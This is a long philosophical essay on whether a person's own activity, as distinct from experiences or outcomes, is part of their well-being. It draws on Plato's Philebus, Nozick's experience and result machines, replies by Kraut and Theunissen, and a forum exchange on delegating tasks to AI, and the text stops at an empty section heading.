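# Receiving and Doing: Must a Person's Values Include Their Own Activity?

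## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. Theories of well-being differ on what makes a life go well, including whether a person's own activity is part of a good life or only a way of getting the things that are. Plato and Aristotle both wrote about this question, and it has become a practical one as AI systems have learned to do much of what people once did for themselves.

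### A lift, a memory and a climb

Suppose a person wants to climb a mountain. They turn down a helicopter ride to the summit, then a surgeon's offer to implant a vivid memory of having climbed it. Finally, a friend offers them a rope and a map for the two-day climb. Vladimir Slepnev used a similar case in 2024 to argue that not every wish is a wish for a result. The case also separates three things that a person may value.

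An experience is how something feels or seems from the inside, such as the ache in the legs or the pride afterwards. An outcome is a state of the world that results from what someone does, such as the person's being on the summit. An activity is something a person does by exercising their own powers, in thought or in the world, such as picking the route, testing a hold, or judging whether the weather will last. A successful climb includes all three, so in ordinary life people seldom have to say which of them mattered. The lift provides the outcome without the activity. The memory provides only the experience of remembering, since the two days on the mountain never took place. If a storm turns a climber back just below the top, the climber has the activity without the outcome.

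A person can be active in a virtual world. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines one that many people share and none of them controls. Climbing Kilimanjaro there takes the same planning, decisions and skill as climbing the real mountain. The climber is therefore active, unlike the helicopter passenger, who is passive despite being in a real place.

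The line between experience and activity is harder to draw when the activity is mental. Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, discusses an argument by the philosopher Richard Kraut that having a thought and having the experience of having it are the same thing. If Kraut is right, nobody could have the full experience of listening closely to a piece of music without listening closely. Theunissen replies that people can seem to themselves to understand and be wrong. A listener may feel that they hear how the parts of a piece fit together when they have misheard it. The reply works for any activity that a person can get wrong, which includes most of the ones people care about. It is weaker for idle daydreaming, where there may be no difference between doing it and seeming to do it.

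Bodily movement is not enough for activity either. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, describes a voter who intends to vote for a candidate but is then forced to do so by that candidate's armed supporters. The voter's hand marks the ballot, and the vote is the one they wanted, but on the economist Amartya Sen's account they have not acted as an agent. Neither would a climber marched up the mountain at gunpoint.

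### Well-being, value, receiving and delegation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines its subject as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". The words "good for" restrict the subject to what benefits that person. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who get the money, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver.

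Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it leads to. The standard example of an instrumental good is wealth, which people want for what it can get them. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also uses this example. One thing can have both kinds of value, so learning that a climb keeps someone fit does not settle whether it is also valuable for its own sake.

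Two people can therefore agree that climbing is good for the climber and disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes which things make up well-being from what makes those things good. One person may say that the climb is good because it is pleasant. The other may say that it is good because it exercises human capacities, and that the pleasure is a welcome extra. They will give the climber the same advice unless the climber can get the pleasure without climbing.

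Receiving means getting an experience or an outcome without producing it oneself. Delegation means having another person or a machine do something one could have done or tried to do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegation from taking advice, because the delegate may plan and carry out the task as well as make suggestions. A climber takes advice by asking a guide about the route, and delegates by sending the guide up to bring back a photograph from the top.

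Keleher's discussion of Sen helps to distinguish receiving something by luck from receiving it because one wanted it. Suppose Alex wants a chocolate cake. If Bailey bakes one by mistake, Alex gets the cake, but not because Alex wanted it. If Bailey bakes it because Alex wants it, Alex's wishes have guided the result, even though Alex did none of the baking. Sen calls this "effective freedom". Keleher argues that a cake baked by mistake should not count as an achievement of Alex's agency, and ranks effective freedom below playing some part in the result oneself. Delegation is close to the second case. A person who delegates keeps some control over the result, and is still active in choosing a goal and explaining it to someone. The more of the choosing the person hands over with the task, the less activity remains.

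### Four views of the three offers

Experientialism is the view that only experiences make a life better or worse for the person living it. Hedonism is the version that counts only pleasure and pain. An experientialist values the lift for how the ride and the view feel, the memory for the pride it brings, and the climb for how it feels at the time and in retrospect. On this view, a perfect simulation of the climb would be as good as the climb itself.

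Experientialism is broader than hedonism. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) takes an example from the philosopher James Griffin that shows the difference. In his last illness, Sigmund Freud preferred to think in torment rather than take drugs that would dull his thoughts. Someone who finds that choice sensible has a reason to doubt hedonism, but may still hold that conscious life is all that counts. Defenders of activity can also cite Freud's choice, since thinking is something a person does, so the example does not settle their disagreement with experientialists.

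On the outcome view, certain states of affairs matter, whoever brings them about. If the state that matters is being on the summit, the lift gets the person there as fully as the climb does, sooner and with less danger, and the memory doesn't get them there at all. Someone who holds this view must say either that the climber was wrong to refuse the lift or that the climber wanted a different state of affairs, one in which they climb the mountain. The second answer widens "outcome" to include the doing itself, and it needs separate treatment.

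The activity view is that a person's own activity has final value and is at least part of their good. On this view, neither the lift nor the memory can replace the climb, because neither contains the activity. Hurka and Tasioulas's discussion of the philosopher Bernard Suits's analysis of games helps explain why taking the helicopter would not achieve the climber's goal. That goal is to reach the top in a specified way, and the rules exclude the most efficient means. People who hold the activity view disagree about how much success matters. For Theunissen, living well means pursuing worthwhile ends successfully, so the climber in the storm has lost part of what the climb was for. Others could give more credit to the attempt.

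On a mixed view, experiences, outcomes and activity all have final value. The climb normally ranks first, but the lift can be the better choice for someone with a ruined knee who has always wanted to see the view, and the memory can have some small value. This is the easiest of the four views to believe, but it gives little guidance until its holders say how much weight each part has, because someone who gives activity almost no final value will accept nearly every lift offered.

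These four views cut across the usual classification of theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Hedonism is a form of experientialism. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, so their verdict on the lift depends on whether this climber wanted to be up there or wanted to climb. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, and activity may or may not be one of those things.

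### Receiving feelings and receiving results

Someone who receives the memory gets only a feeling, while someone who receives the lift really reaches the summit. Both are cases of receiving, but an argument against the first may not apply to the second. The best-known argument in this area is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience a person likes, and it is primarily an argument against being content with feelings. A person could accept all of it and still want only real results that other people produce.

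Hawkins gives two possible reasons why, if experientialism is false, a life with false experiences could be worse than a life with the same experiences and real events behind them. The facts may not be as the person wants them to be, or the person may be ignorant of the facts. Neither explanation refers to the person's activity, and Hawkins observes that philosophers have tended to overlook the second.

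The implanted memory is open to all three complaints. The person never reached the summit, falsely believes that they did, and did nothing to get there. If the surgeon tells them afterwards that the memory is artificial, they lose the false belief, but the other two complaints remain. If they knowingly take the helicopter to the summit, the only remaining complaint is that they did not climb. The helicopter ride is therefore a better test of the activity view than the implanted memory or any other case that involves deception.

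The same test applies to goals much larger than a summit. Keleher imagines someone who wants violence to end in two countries but works for peace in only one of them. Peace comes to both. On the outcome view, the two results are equally good as far as that person's goals go. On the activity view, the part the person played may add something in the country where they worked. This is a claim about what is good for the person. Much else is at stake in a war, so someone can hold the activity view without thinking that the person's part matters more than the peace, though the claim can look self-absorbed.

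### What is good for a person and what the person values

The climber's refusal of the lift is much stronger evidence of what the climber values than of what is good for the climber. As Hawkins stresses, people want many things besides their own welfare. They want their children to thrive, and they sometimes want to know things even when knowing will do them no good. Experientialism is a theory about what is good for people, not what they choose, so it could be true even if everybody refused the implanted memory.

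Sen builds the same distinction into the approach that Keleher examines. A person's agency goals are whatever goals they have chosen to pursue, and achieving them may raise or lower their own well-being. A mountaineer who loses fingers to frostbite on a route they had dreamed of for years may have achieved an agency goal but reduced their well-being.

Activity might also be good for a person who does not care about it at all. Some philosophers find that idea élitist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which certain goods have value of their own but benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Under that compromise, a person who neither enjoys nor wants activity would lose nothing by a life spent taking lifts.

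The question of whether a person's values must include their own activity has at least two readings. The first is about what people value, including whether they do care about doing things for its own sake and whether someone could coherently care only about receiving. A second is about welfare, and whether a person who cared only about receiving would have a worse life for it.

Nobody disputes that doing things has instrumental value. It builds strength and skill, brings money and company, and keeps a person from depending on helpers who may fail or want something in return. Hedonists can also recommend it because people tend to find pleasure when they are absorbed in a game or a book and tend to miss it when they aim at it directly. Suleyman Moollan's *What's the Value of Mountaineering?*, in Philosophy Now, considers an explanation of this kind, that climbers climb because they enjoy it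 and the mountain is a means to happiness. The dispute is over whether activity would still have value if some other means produced all the same benefits. If a lift left the passenger as fit, as proud and as well liked as the climb would have, defenders of activity would still see a loss, but experientialists would not.

### The kinds of evidence

A thought experiment can do what real life never does: give two people identical feelings when only one of them has really made a climb. This lets readers judge a claim about final value directly, but they may be reacting to something else. Hawkins notes that when people are asked whether they would choose an experience machine for themselves, their answers may reflect fear that it will break down, attachment to the life they already have, or wishes that have nothing to do with their own welfare. Following Crisp, Hawkins prefers to compare two completed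 lives and ask which went better for the person who lived it. This removes most of the distractions, but an experientialist may still not share the resulting judgement.

Theoretical arguments start from general principles. For example, Van der Deijl (2020), in *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare*, argues that a theory of well-being should also identify which beings have any well-being, and that this answer should fit with its account of what well-being is. Such an argument can reveal a hidden problem in a view that handles particular cases well, but it can be no more secure than its premises, which also rest on reflective judgement.

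Surveys and experiments can measure what people would choose, which philosophers otherwise have to guess. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about delegating various tasks to AI, and those who worried that automation would reduce their personal fulfilment were less willing to delegate. This is evidence about what people value, but it does not show that they are right about their own good. "Fulfilment" could also mean either the doing itself or a feeling that the doing brings. An experiment can separate these only if it offers people the feeling or the result without the doing and measures what they give up.

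Studies of people's lives come closest to well-being as people live it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who do not work or do not need to, including retirees and lottery winners. Some use events such as factory closures, which help to separate cause from coincidence. But researchers have to decide what to measure. Mood questionnaires record experiences, while life-satisfaction scales record people's judgments of their lives by their own standards. The scales that psychologists call eudaimonic measure purpose, autonomy and personal growth, which is already close to measuring how active a life is. If passive people scored badly on a eudaimonic scale, a hedonist would have little reason to change their mind, because hedonists do not accept that such a scale measures well-being. The same finding on a mood scale would show only that activity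 is a good means to feeling well.

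## Passive lives in Plato and Nozick

Philosophers have long tested theories of the good life by imagining a person who has plenty of pleasure and does very little. An early example is in Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), and the best known is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974). Both philosophers argued that pleasure is not all a person needs. Neither was asking only about activity, so we need some care in working out what their examples show about it.

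### Plato's shellfish

In the dialogue, Socrates and Protarchus, who defends pleasure, debate whether the good is pleasure or wisdom. They first agree that the good is perfect, that every intelligent being pursues it, and that it is sufficient, meaning that someone who has it needs nothing else. Socrates then proposes to examine a life of pleasure without wisdom and a life of wisdom without pleasure. If a person living either life would need anything more, that life does not contain the good.

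Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and sees no reason to want intelligence as well. Socrates responds by describing that life without any mental powers. Without intellect, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he could not recall past enjoyment. Without true opinion, he could not think he was enjoying himself at the time, and without the power to calculate, he could not expect future pleasure. Socrates concludes that this would be the life of "a mollusc or some other shell-fish like the oyster", which leaves Protarchus speechless.

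Protarchus also rejects the life of pure mind. He says that nobody would choose wisdom and perfect memory with no share in pleasure or pain, and that everyone would prefer a mixture of mind and pleasure. Socrates then says only that mind is closer than pleasure to whatever makes the mixed life good, and does not claim first place for mind.

Plato tests whether pleasure is sufficient by itself, which leaves open whether activity has value. The powers that Socrates takes away are all ways of noticing, remembering or expecting pleasure. A hedonist can say that people need them because it is pleasant to know one is happy and to remember or look forward to other happy times. A person could also have all these powers, and so not live like a shellfish, yet hardly do anything except enjoy pleasures that other people supplied.

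The trouble with the oyster might also be that its experience is so poor. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, argues this about a similar oyster invented by the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. McTaggart held that a life of faint pleasure would be better than the best human life if it lasted long enough. Kraut replies that some human goods belong to a higher order, so enough of them is better than any quantity of an oyster's pleasures. He then imagines a three-year-old girl who enters an experience machine to taste chocolate cake without interruption. When she comes out at five, she asks for two more years. Kraut thinks that she has chosen badly because her experience is so narrow, and that eating real cake day and night would leave her no better off.

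If Kraut is right, the oyster example shows only that people need richer experience than an oyster has. A better test of whether they also need activity would be a person who has experiences as rich as anyone's but does nothing.

### The experience machine and the "indeterminate blob"

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, tries to describe such a person. Scientists stimulate someone's brain so that they think and feel they are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while they float in a tank. They choose two years of experiences from a large library drawn from other people's lives, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two. While inside, they do not know that they are in a tank. Nozick adds that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

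Nozick expects his readers to refuse, and gives three reasons. The first is that people want "to do certain things" as well as to experience doing them. In some cases, he says, they want the experience only because they want to do the thing. For example, someone who longs to know how it feels to finish a novel usually wants to have written one. Nozick then asks, in brackets, why people want to do things rather than merely experience doing them, but he does not answer. A defender of the activity view needs to answer this question most.

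The next reason concerns character. "Someone floating in a tank is an indeterminate blob," Nozick writes. He thinks there is no fact about whether a person who has been in there for a long time is courageous, kind, intelligent, witty or loving, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Kraut takes him to assume that moral character requires effective choices between real alternatives, and that the person in the tank makes none. (Slepnev's blob is different: it is a being that wants only to receive.) One could object that a brave person remains brave while asleep. But Nozick's person has been in the tank for a long time, and it is harder to believe that someone stays brave through thirty years with no occasion for courage.

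Nozick's last reason for refusing the experience machine is that it confines people to a reality made by other people, with no contact with anything deeper. This has little to do with activity, since someone might hope to make such contact by sitting still. Nozick mentions psychoactive drugs, which some people regard as small experience machines and others as a way to a deeper reality.

Someone who refuses the machine might have any of these reasons. Nozick separates them by imagining further machines, each supplying something the earlier ones lacked.

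### The transformation machine and the result machine

Nozick introduces the transformation machine to deal with the worry about character. It turns its user into any sort of person they would like to be, as long as they remain themselves. A timid person could become brave and witty before plugging in to the experience machine. Nozick thinks that surely nobody would do this, and concludes that something matters besides a person's experiences and what the person is like. He also considers whether the trouble is a mismatch between the two, as when a coward has a hero's experiences. The designers could prevent that by limiting the experience machine to experiences possible for the sort of person inside it, but Nozick thinks people would still refuse.

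Nozick does not explain how the new character would last. If a long stay in the tank leaves no fact about whether someone is brave, becoming brave before entering will not help for long. Perhaps the transformation machine could preserve the trait, but the user would then be a brave person who never did anything brave, and many people who wish they were braver would feel that this was not what they wanted.

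Nozick then asks whether people want to make a difference in the world. The result machine produces any result that its user would have produced, and "injects your vector input into any joint activity". A vector is a quantity with a size and a direction, like a push. If ten people are pushing a car and one of them leaves to use the machine, it supplies that person's push, so the car still moves. It does the same for larger joint projects, such as a political campaign.

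Nozick describes this machine in a single sentence and never says outright that people would refuse it. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all the machines. He wonders whether it is a mistake to look for further functions that machines cannot perform, and suggests that people may want to live "(an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality", which he says machines cannot do for them. He believes this has surprising connections with free will and with causal accounts of knowledge, but he leaves those aside. His immediate argument is about animals. He thinks that until people know what matters to them besides felt experience, and know that it does not also matter for animals, they cannot claim that animals' feelings are the only limit on how people may treat animals.

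### Why the result machine tests the outcome view

People who hold the outcome view have their own reason to refuse the experience machine, because floating in a tank will not make a novel exist or a disease disappear.

Nozick's result machine produces whatever results its user would have produced. The novel the user would have written appears in the shops, word for word, and the disease disappears on the day the user would have found a cure. On the outcome view, the user has lost nothing. Anyone who still thinks the user is missing something good needs an explanation other than results, and the obvious one is the user's own activity.

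Nozick does not make clear whether someone would use the machines together or one at a time. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, a set of teaching notes, takes the result machine to provide the experiences, the character and the results together. On that reading the user is still in a tank and still deceived, so a reader who dislikes the idea may be reacting to the deception. A case in which the user is awake and knows what the machine does would be a better test of the outcome view. The user could stay at home while the machine produced their novel, read it in the evening, and know that they had not written it. Like the helicopter passenger, they would have the outcome without the activity or any false belief.

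In this form the machine is much less disturbing. Most people would let it do their taxes, and few would insist on curing a disease themselves if that meant a single extra death. They might still want to write their own novels. These reactions fit a mixed view.

It also matters who does the choosing. A machine that produces whatever its user "would produce" might work from facts about that person, without instructions. Or the user might ask for particular results, and would still be setting goals and judging what was worth having. Only the machine that works without instructions takes over everything. But Nozick claims that a person in the tank is an indeterminate blob, and there may be no fact about what such a blob would have done. The machine would have to rely on the person's character at the time they plugged in.

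The machine cannot produce some results. If a father wants to know his daughter well and be known well by her, no machine can bring that about in his absence. A defender of the outcome view can say that people hesitate to use the machine because it cannot produce such outcomes. This reply works for friendship and family. For the novel, the defender would have to say that the desired outcome was "a novel written by me", which is an outcome only in the wider sense that includes the doing itself.

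### Nozick's later version

Nozick changed some details of the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). People now plug in for life, "friendly and trustworthy beings" from another galaxy provide the machines, and users can set a random device to surprise them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers this version because the thought of waking every two years put off some readers of the earlier one, and that has little to do with whether reality matters.

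In 1989 Nozick also stated the question more exactly. In 1974 he had written about what "matters to us", which the philosopher Fred Feldman read as a claim about psychology. In 1989 he calls it a question of value, and asks whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for the best. He sets aside whether it would be better than torture, and whether anyone can know that they are not already on such a machine. He thinks contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. He denies that the machine is inadequate merely because it does not give people something they want.

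Nozick's account of what is missing changes too. The 1974 passage ends with living actively, while the later one is mainly about being connected to reality. That connection includes "altering it and creating new actuality ourselves", but also exploring the world and responding to it. His main example is a person whose satisfactions depend on deceptions they never detect. The critics who praise this person's art snicker in private, the apparently faithful partner has affairs, and the children secretly detest their parent. Few people would want such a life for their own children. Yet this person makes art and raises a family, and lacks truth and love rather than activity. The example is therefore strong evidence against experientialism but little evidence that activity matters.

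Nozick returns to activity when he discusses choice. He thinks a person on the machine would make no choices, and certainly no free ones, and that people want to choose freely and not merely seem to. This is separate from his worry about being alone in an illusion. He imagines everyone floating in one tank and sharing a coordinated illusion, and finds this less objectionable but still objectionable, since people want both the sharing and the reality. He does not object to a short visit, which might teach someone something or give them harmless pleasure.

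### Kraut's reply

Whether a person on Nozick's experience machine really does nothing depends on what it takes to have a lifelike experience. Kraut is an experientialist but not a hedonist. He says it would be better to count intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment as parts of well-being than to count knowledge, love and accomplishment themselves. His book *The Quality of Life* (2018) contains a long reply to Nozick, which Theunissen reconstructs before answering.

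The reply starts with a concert at Carnegie Hall. A person who is really there attends to the music, notices a phrase and finds it ingenious. Suppose someone orders this experience from the machine. If the machine leaves out the listener's responses, the experience will not be like the real one, as Nozick promised it would be. If a technician writes the responses in advance, the listener will have thoughts and feelings that seem to be someone else's, which is also unlike ordinary listening. Or the machine might supply the experience of thinking about the music while the listener is not thinking about it. Kraut calls this incoherent because, on his view, to experience having a thought is to have it. A machine that delivers the full experience must therefore leave the listener's mind active.

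In his 2017 lectures, Kraut applies a similar argument to Nozick's example of reading an interesting book. He agrees that if the machine supplied only a dreamlike picture of oneself turning pages and thinking "how interesting", this would be worth much less than reading. But a better machine could convey every word. The person in the tank could then wonder whether the author was right, picture the characters and be annoyed by the ending. They would be wrong only about the chair, the lamp and the paper. If the book was about physics, they would learn physics, and so would have some contact with the real world. Kraut doubts that Nozick had such a powerful machine in mind.

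Kraut thinks that if Nozick objects even to this machine because the person inside has no effect on the world, he must also object to a life devoted to literature. Novel readers barely move, cannot change the book, and spend hours alone with characters who never existed. Kraut compares anyone who thinks little of such a life to Thomas Gradgrind, the teacher in Dickens's *Hard Times* who values only facts. Kraut makes a similar argument about music. Bach's sonatas for unaccompanied violin are not about anything outside themselves, so a person who hears them in the tank with full attention is no worse off for being wrong about where the sound comes from.

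The philosopher Jeff McMahan, reviewing *The Quality of Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Nozick's user is passive and has only the illusion of choosing, while Kraut's user reacts as they would in ordinary life and a technician supplies new experiences in response. They could play chess against the technician, or write a novel no better than their talent allowed, though the technician could arrange for glowing reviews and a Nobel Prize. McMahan accepts that chess, tennis, music and good food would be as good, or nearly as good, in Kraut's machine as outside it, and he is open to saying the same about writing a masterpiece. He cannot accept it about loving people who do not exist, and suspects that no argument could settle that disagreement.

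Kraut's reply combines two independent claims, that lifelike experience contains mental activity and that activity benefits a person only through the experience that comes with it. A defender of the activity view can welcome the first, since it means that the person in Kraut's machine is thinking, judging and making decisions. The first claim also weakens Nozick's remark about the blob, because if the experiences are as lifelike as Kraut requires, the person in the tank has a character. Someone who runs into what they take to be a burning house, to save what they take to be a child, is brave even if both are illusions.

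Kraut's argument is weakest in the case of the technician who writes the thoughts in advance. Kraut thinks these thoughts would seem alien, but a sufficiently skilled technician could presumably also supply the feeling that they were the listener's own. The listener would then have the thoughts without having worked them out. Kraut's claim is most secure when a thought simply occurs to someone, which is also when thinking is closest to receiving. Following an argument, or deciding what to make of a difficult passage, requires a person to exercise their own powers. To be sure of including that, the machine must leave some things for its user to do. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, describes how a machine could do this by giving the user better options to choose from instead of playing the equivalent of a videotape.

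### Theunissen's answer

Theunissen's answer to Kraut depends on the difference between succeeding at an activity and only seeming to succeed. If understanding a piece of music is the same experience as only seeming to understand it, Kraut has to say that a listener who mishears the piece is doing as well as one who understands it. He seems ready to say so, since he holds that a mathematician's experience is the same whether or not the reasoning amounts to a proof. But then a person can have the whole experience without the successful activity, and Kraut can no longer say that the two always go together.

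Suppose instead that understanding and seeming to understand are different experiences, even if the listener can't tell them apart. Kraut can then agree that real understanding is better. But nobody could order real understanding in advance. A trained musician brings the ability to understand into the machine, but people with that ability still make mistakes, so the technician can guarantee only that the musician will seem to understand.

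This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could supply any experience on request. Kraut could still make the weaker claim that life in the machine includes the activity of trying to understand, since the listener who gets the music wrong tries as hard as the one who gets it right. The argument would then be about whether success is good for a person in itself, and Theunissen thinks it is.

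Theunissen's other example, which comes from Crisp by way of Kraut, concerns two novelists who do the same imaginative work and finish the same great novel. One lives in the real world, where the book exists. The other is in the machine, and the book exists only in the novelist's mind. Kraut holds that what happens to the real book, including whether anyone reads it, makes no difference to how well its author's life goes. Theunissen disagrees, whether or not the book is read. If it is unread, someone may still find the manuscript in a library and get from it what a great novel can give. If people do read and appreciate it, the author has done what they set out to do, even if they never hear about it. An author who never hears has missed a pleasure they deserved, but Theunissen calls that pleasure "the flower but not the fruit".

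Many people will agree that being read is good for an author who knows about it, but fewer will agree when the author never finds out. Kraut finds it mysterious how events in other people's minds could affect the life of an author who is unaware of them. Theunissen replies, in effect, that succeeding at what one set out to do is good for a person, but this may not persuade someone who doesn't already believe it.

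The example also gives less support than it appears to for the claim that activity matters for its own sake. Both novelists planned, invented and revised. The one in the real world also has a book and perhaps readers, but these are outcomes, so a person who holds the outcome view could accept everything Theunissen says about the case. A better test would need a book that exists and finds readers but that its supposed author did not write, which is what Nozick's result machine would produce. McMahan's review suggests another way to separate activity from outcomes. The technician could send the novel out of Kraut's machine to be published in the real world. The person in the tank would then have written a real book for real readers, and Theunissen's contrast between the two novelists would disappear.

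Kraut also argues that activity is good only because of the consciousness it involves. Adapting an example of Aristotle's, he imagines a mathematician who solves a difficult problem while asleep and remembers nothing on waking. The solution does the mathematician no good, so Kraut concludes that the value of solving a problem lies in the experience of exploring it. Theunissen replies that this does not follow. Even if activities benefit people only when they are conscious of them, the benefit may still come from the activity. This mathematician has also lost the chance to write up the proof, discuss it with colleagues and publish it. Mathematicians work on problems to understand them, and understanding shows in what a person can go on to do.

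Theunissen is right that something can be necessary for a good without being what makes it good. People cannot hold a conversation without air, for example, but air is not what makes a conversation good. This reply blocks Kraut's argument but does not prove that activity has final value. It also leaves room for the view that what benefits people is successful activity they are conscious of.

As a fallback, Kraut suggests that even if some goods are not experiences, any amount of them might be worth less than a sufficient amount of good experience. Activity could then have final value and still never be worth giving up a rich inner life for. Kraut offers this only as a possibility, but to rule it out, defenders of activity would have to show both that activity has final value and how much.

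### How much the thought experiment can prove

Surveys find that most people decline the experience machine, though some of them may simply prefer the life they already have. Even a unanimous refusal would show only what people value, which may differ from what makes them better off. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being*, describes a stamp collector who cares about completing the collection for its own sake, but may be better off for it only because of the pleasure and patience it brings. Kawall also imagines an offer, with no machine involved, of a happier and more productive life on condition that one never sees one's family again. Most people would refuse that too.

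Bramble replies that Nozick's argument does not depend on what people would choose. In Bramble's reconstruction, the premises are that plugging in would not be best for a person, and that it would be best if hedonism were true. The question "would you plug in?" only helps readers see that the first premise is true. So it does not matter if some people refuse because they dislike wires or fear a breakdown, as long as life in the machine still seems bad for someone when the wires cause no trouble and nothing breaks. Nozick gives no further argument for the first premise and relies on readers to find it plausible.

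Some critics say that people would find the premise plausible even if it were false. Matthew Silverstein argues that people come to want contact with reality because wanting it tends to make them happy, and that this desire influences their judgements about well-being. Crisp's evolutionary explanation applies directly to activity. He argues that early humans who felt that accomplishment mattered in itself would have been better hunters, and that their companions would have rewarded them with food and status. Bramble asks how a person's own desire becomes a judgement about what is good for people in general, and which judgements would survive this kind of criticism. The second question is difficult for hedonists, because an attraction to pleasure must have helped people's ancestors too. Bramble finds the premise highly intuitive, but doubts that he cares about contact with reality for its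 own sake.

Hedonists can also attack the other premise. Feldman has proposed a hedonism on which pleasure in something true is worth more than pleasure in something false, so most of the pleasures in the tank would count for less. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Bramble argues that the machine might not be able to supply the full pleasures of love and friendship, which in real life seem to depend on being with someone who really loves you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this breaks the rules of the thought experiment, since Nozick says the machine can supply the pleasure of being loved.

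Bramble meets that difficulty with another machine, the "Same-Experiences Machine", which calculates exactly what a person would have experienced in the real world and feeds them those experiences. Plugging in to this machine seems to him no worse than staying out, although he accepts that not everyone will agree. If he is right, the case counts against the activity view as well as against Nozick, since the user gives up a lifetime of real activity and loses nothing. It also suggests that some of the horror of Nozick's original machine comes from things other than the loss of activity. In a passage about the original machine from his book *Life is Hard*, quoted in his newsletter *Under the Net*, Kieran Setiya says that nobody would wish a person they loved to be "imprisoned in a vat, alone forever, duped". Imprisonment, solitude and deception are each bad enough to explain that reaction,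 and none of them is the same as inactivity.

The machine may be a problem for desire theories as well as hedonism. Desire theorists usually say that plugging in is bad because most people want real friends and accomplishments. Bramble answers that most people think someone who says they would be happy to plug in is making a mistake, even though the machine would give that person what they want. Someone who believes that activity is good even for those who do not care about it can appeal to the same reaction.

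Crisp considers the whole discussion a distraction. The objection applies to every theory that attaches no importance to being in the real world, and Crisp finds it hard to see why that should matter in itself. To show that knowledge is good for people, he says, we need only imagine two people with equal pleasure, one of whom knows much more. We can test activity the same way, by imagining two people with equal pleasure and equal results, only one of whom did anything to bring about those results.

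Crisp comes close to such a test by contrasting the shared virtual world of the Kilimanjaro climb with a machine that only plays back other people's experiences. Neither is real, so a person who would accept the shared world and refuse the playback must object to something other than unreality. That might be passivity, but it might also be loneliness, since the playback contains no other people. It would be fairer to compare the playback with a virtual world that a person explored alone, making every decision themselves.

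## The blob argument and Wei Dai's replies

In October 2025 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, and Wei Dai argued about delegation in about a dozen short comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and for many years of writing on decision theory and AI safety. Slepnev argues that a person who valued only receiving would have no use for a brain, and Dai is willing to hand over even the work he cares about most.

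### How the exchange began

Dai had asked what other members would think of adding AI features to the forum. One would summarise a poster's background and distinctive ideas for anyone about to reply. Another would predict what a particular person might think about a question. Slepnev answered that browser extensions could do these things, but that he would rather people didn't use them. He already found it alienating to talk with strangers by text, and thought it would be worse if they read an AI's version of his comments and an AI's summary of his profile.

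Dai thought the tools were better than the likely alternative. Without them, when he doesn't understand a comment, he will most likely move on rather than ask the writer to explain. He also seems to change his mind more easily when he argues with an AI's version of someone's view, perhaps because he feels less need to prove that he was right all along.

Slepnev replied that if everyone did this, people would end up treating understanding each other as a chore for machines. He said a large part of his values are "chores that I don't want to outsource". Dai found this attitude hard to understand. He could not think of any chore he wanted to keep for its own sake, and worried only about whether he could trust the results. He asked where Slepnev drew the line, and whether people who would happily outsource all their chores were wrong in some way.

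An example from Royalty (2026), *Will AI Pet My Dog for Me?*, may make Slepnev's phrase easier for dog owners to understand. Royalty describes paying a walker to take the dog out in the afternoon, when a walk interrupts the working day, and considers handing over the rest of the dog's care too. An owner who did that would still have a healthy dog but would no longer be looking after it.

Slepnev told Dai that he had no line to draw, only an intuition. If his values were only about receiving things from the universe, their logical endpoint would be "a kind of blob" that doesn't need a brain. If they were about doing things himself, the endpoint would be Leonardo da Vinci, which he found obviously better. He therefore wants to do mathematics, play instruments, find his way without a map and understand people himself, even if machines could do these things better and more cheaply. He seems to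 live by this, as he has never carried a smartphone and often memorises the route at home before going somewhere unfamiliar.

### The argument step by step

Slepnev gave the argument in three sentences and left some of the steps unstated. A fuller version goes like this:

1. If a person's values are only about receiving, their own powers of thought and action have at most instrumental value for them.
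2. If machines supplied everything such a person wanted, the person would not need those powers.
3. The logical endpoint of values that are only about receiving is therefore a blob without a brain.
4. The logical endpoint of values about doing things oneself is someone like Leonardo da Vinci.
5. Leonardo's life is obviously better than the blob's.
6. If one set of values has a better endpoint than another, it is the better set to have.
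7. It is therefore better to value doing things oneself than to value only receiving.

Slepnev moves too quickly from not needing a brain to not having one. People who drive everywhere don't need strong legs, but that gives them no reason to want weak ones. A receiver might keep an idle brain in case the machines broke down. To reach the blob, Slepnev would have to add that a brain takes resources to maintain and that the person wants as much as possible of whatever they receive, so they would give up the brain to get more. But many people who like receiving things would be satisfied once they had enough.

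Slepnev may not need so strong a claim. It is troubling enough that someone could lose the power to think and have nothing to regret as long as the deliveries kept coming. On this weaker version, a pure receiver would have no objection to reaching the endpoint, whether or not they had a reason to.

### What a receiver needs a mind for

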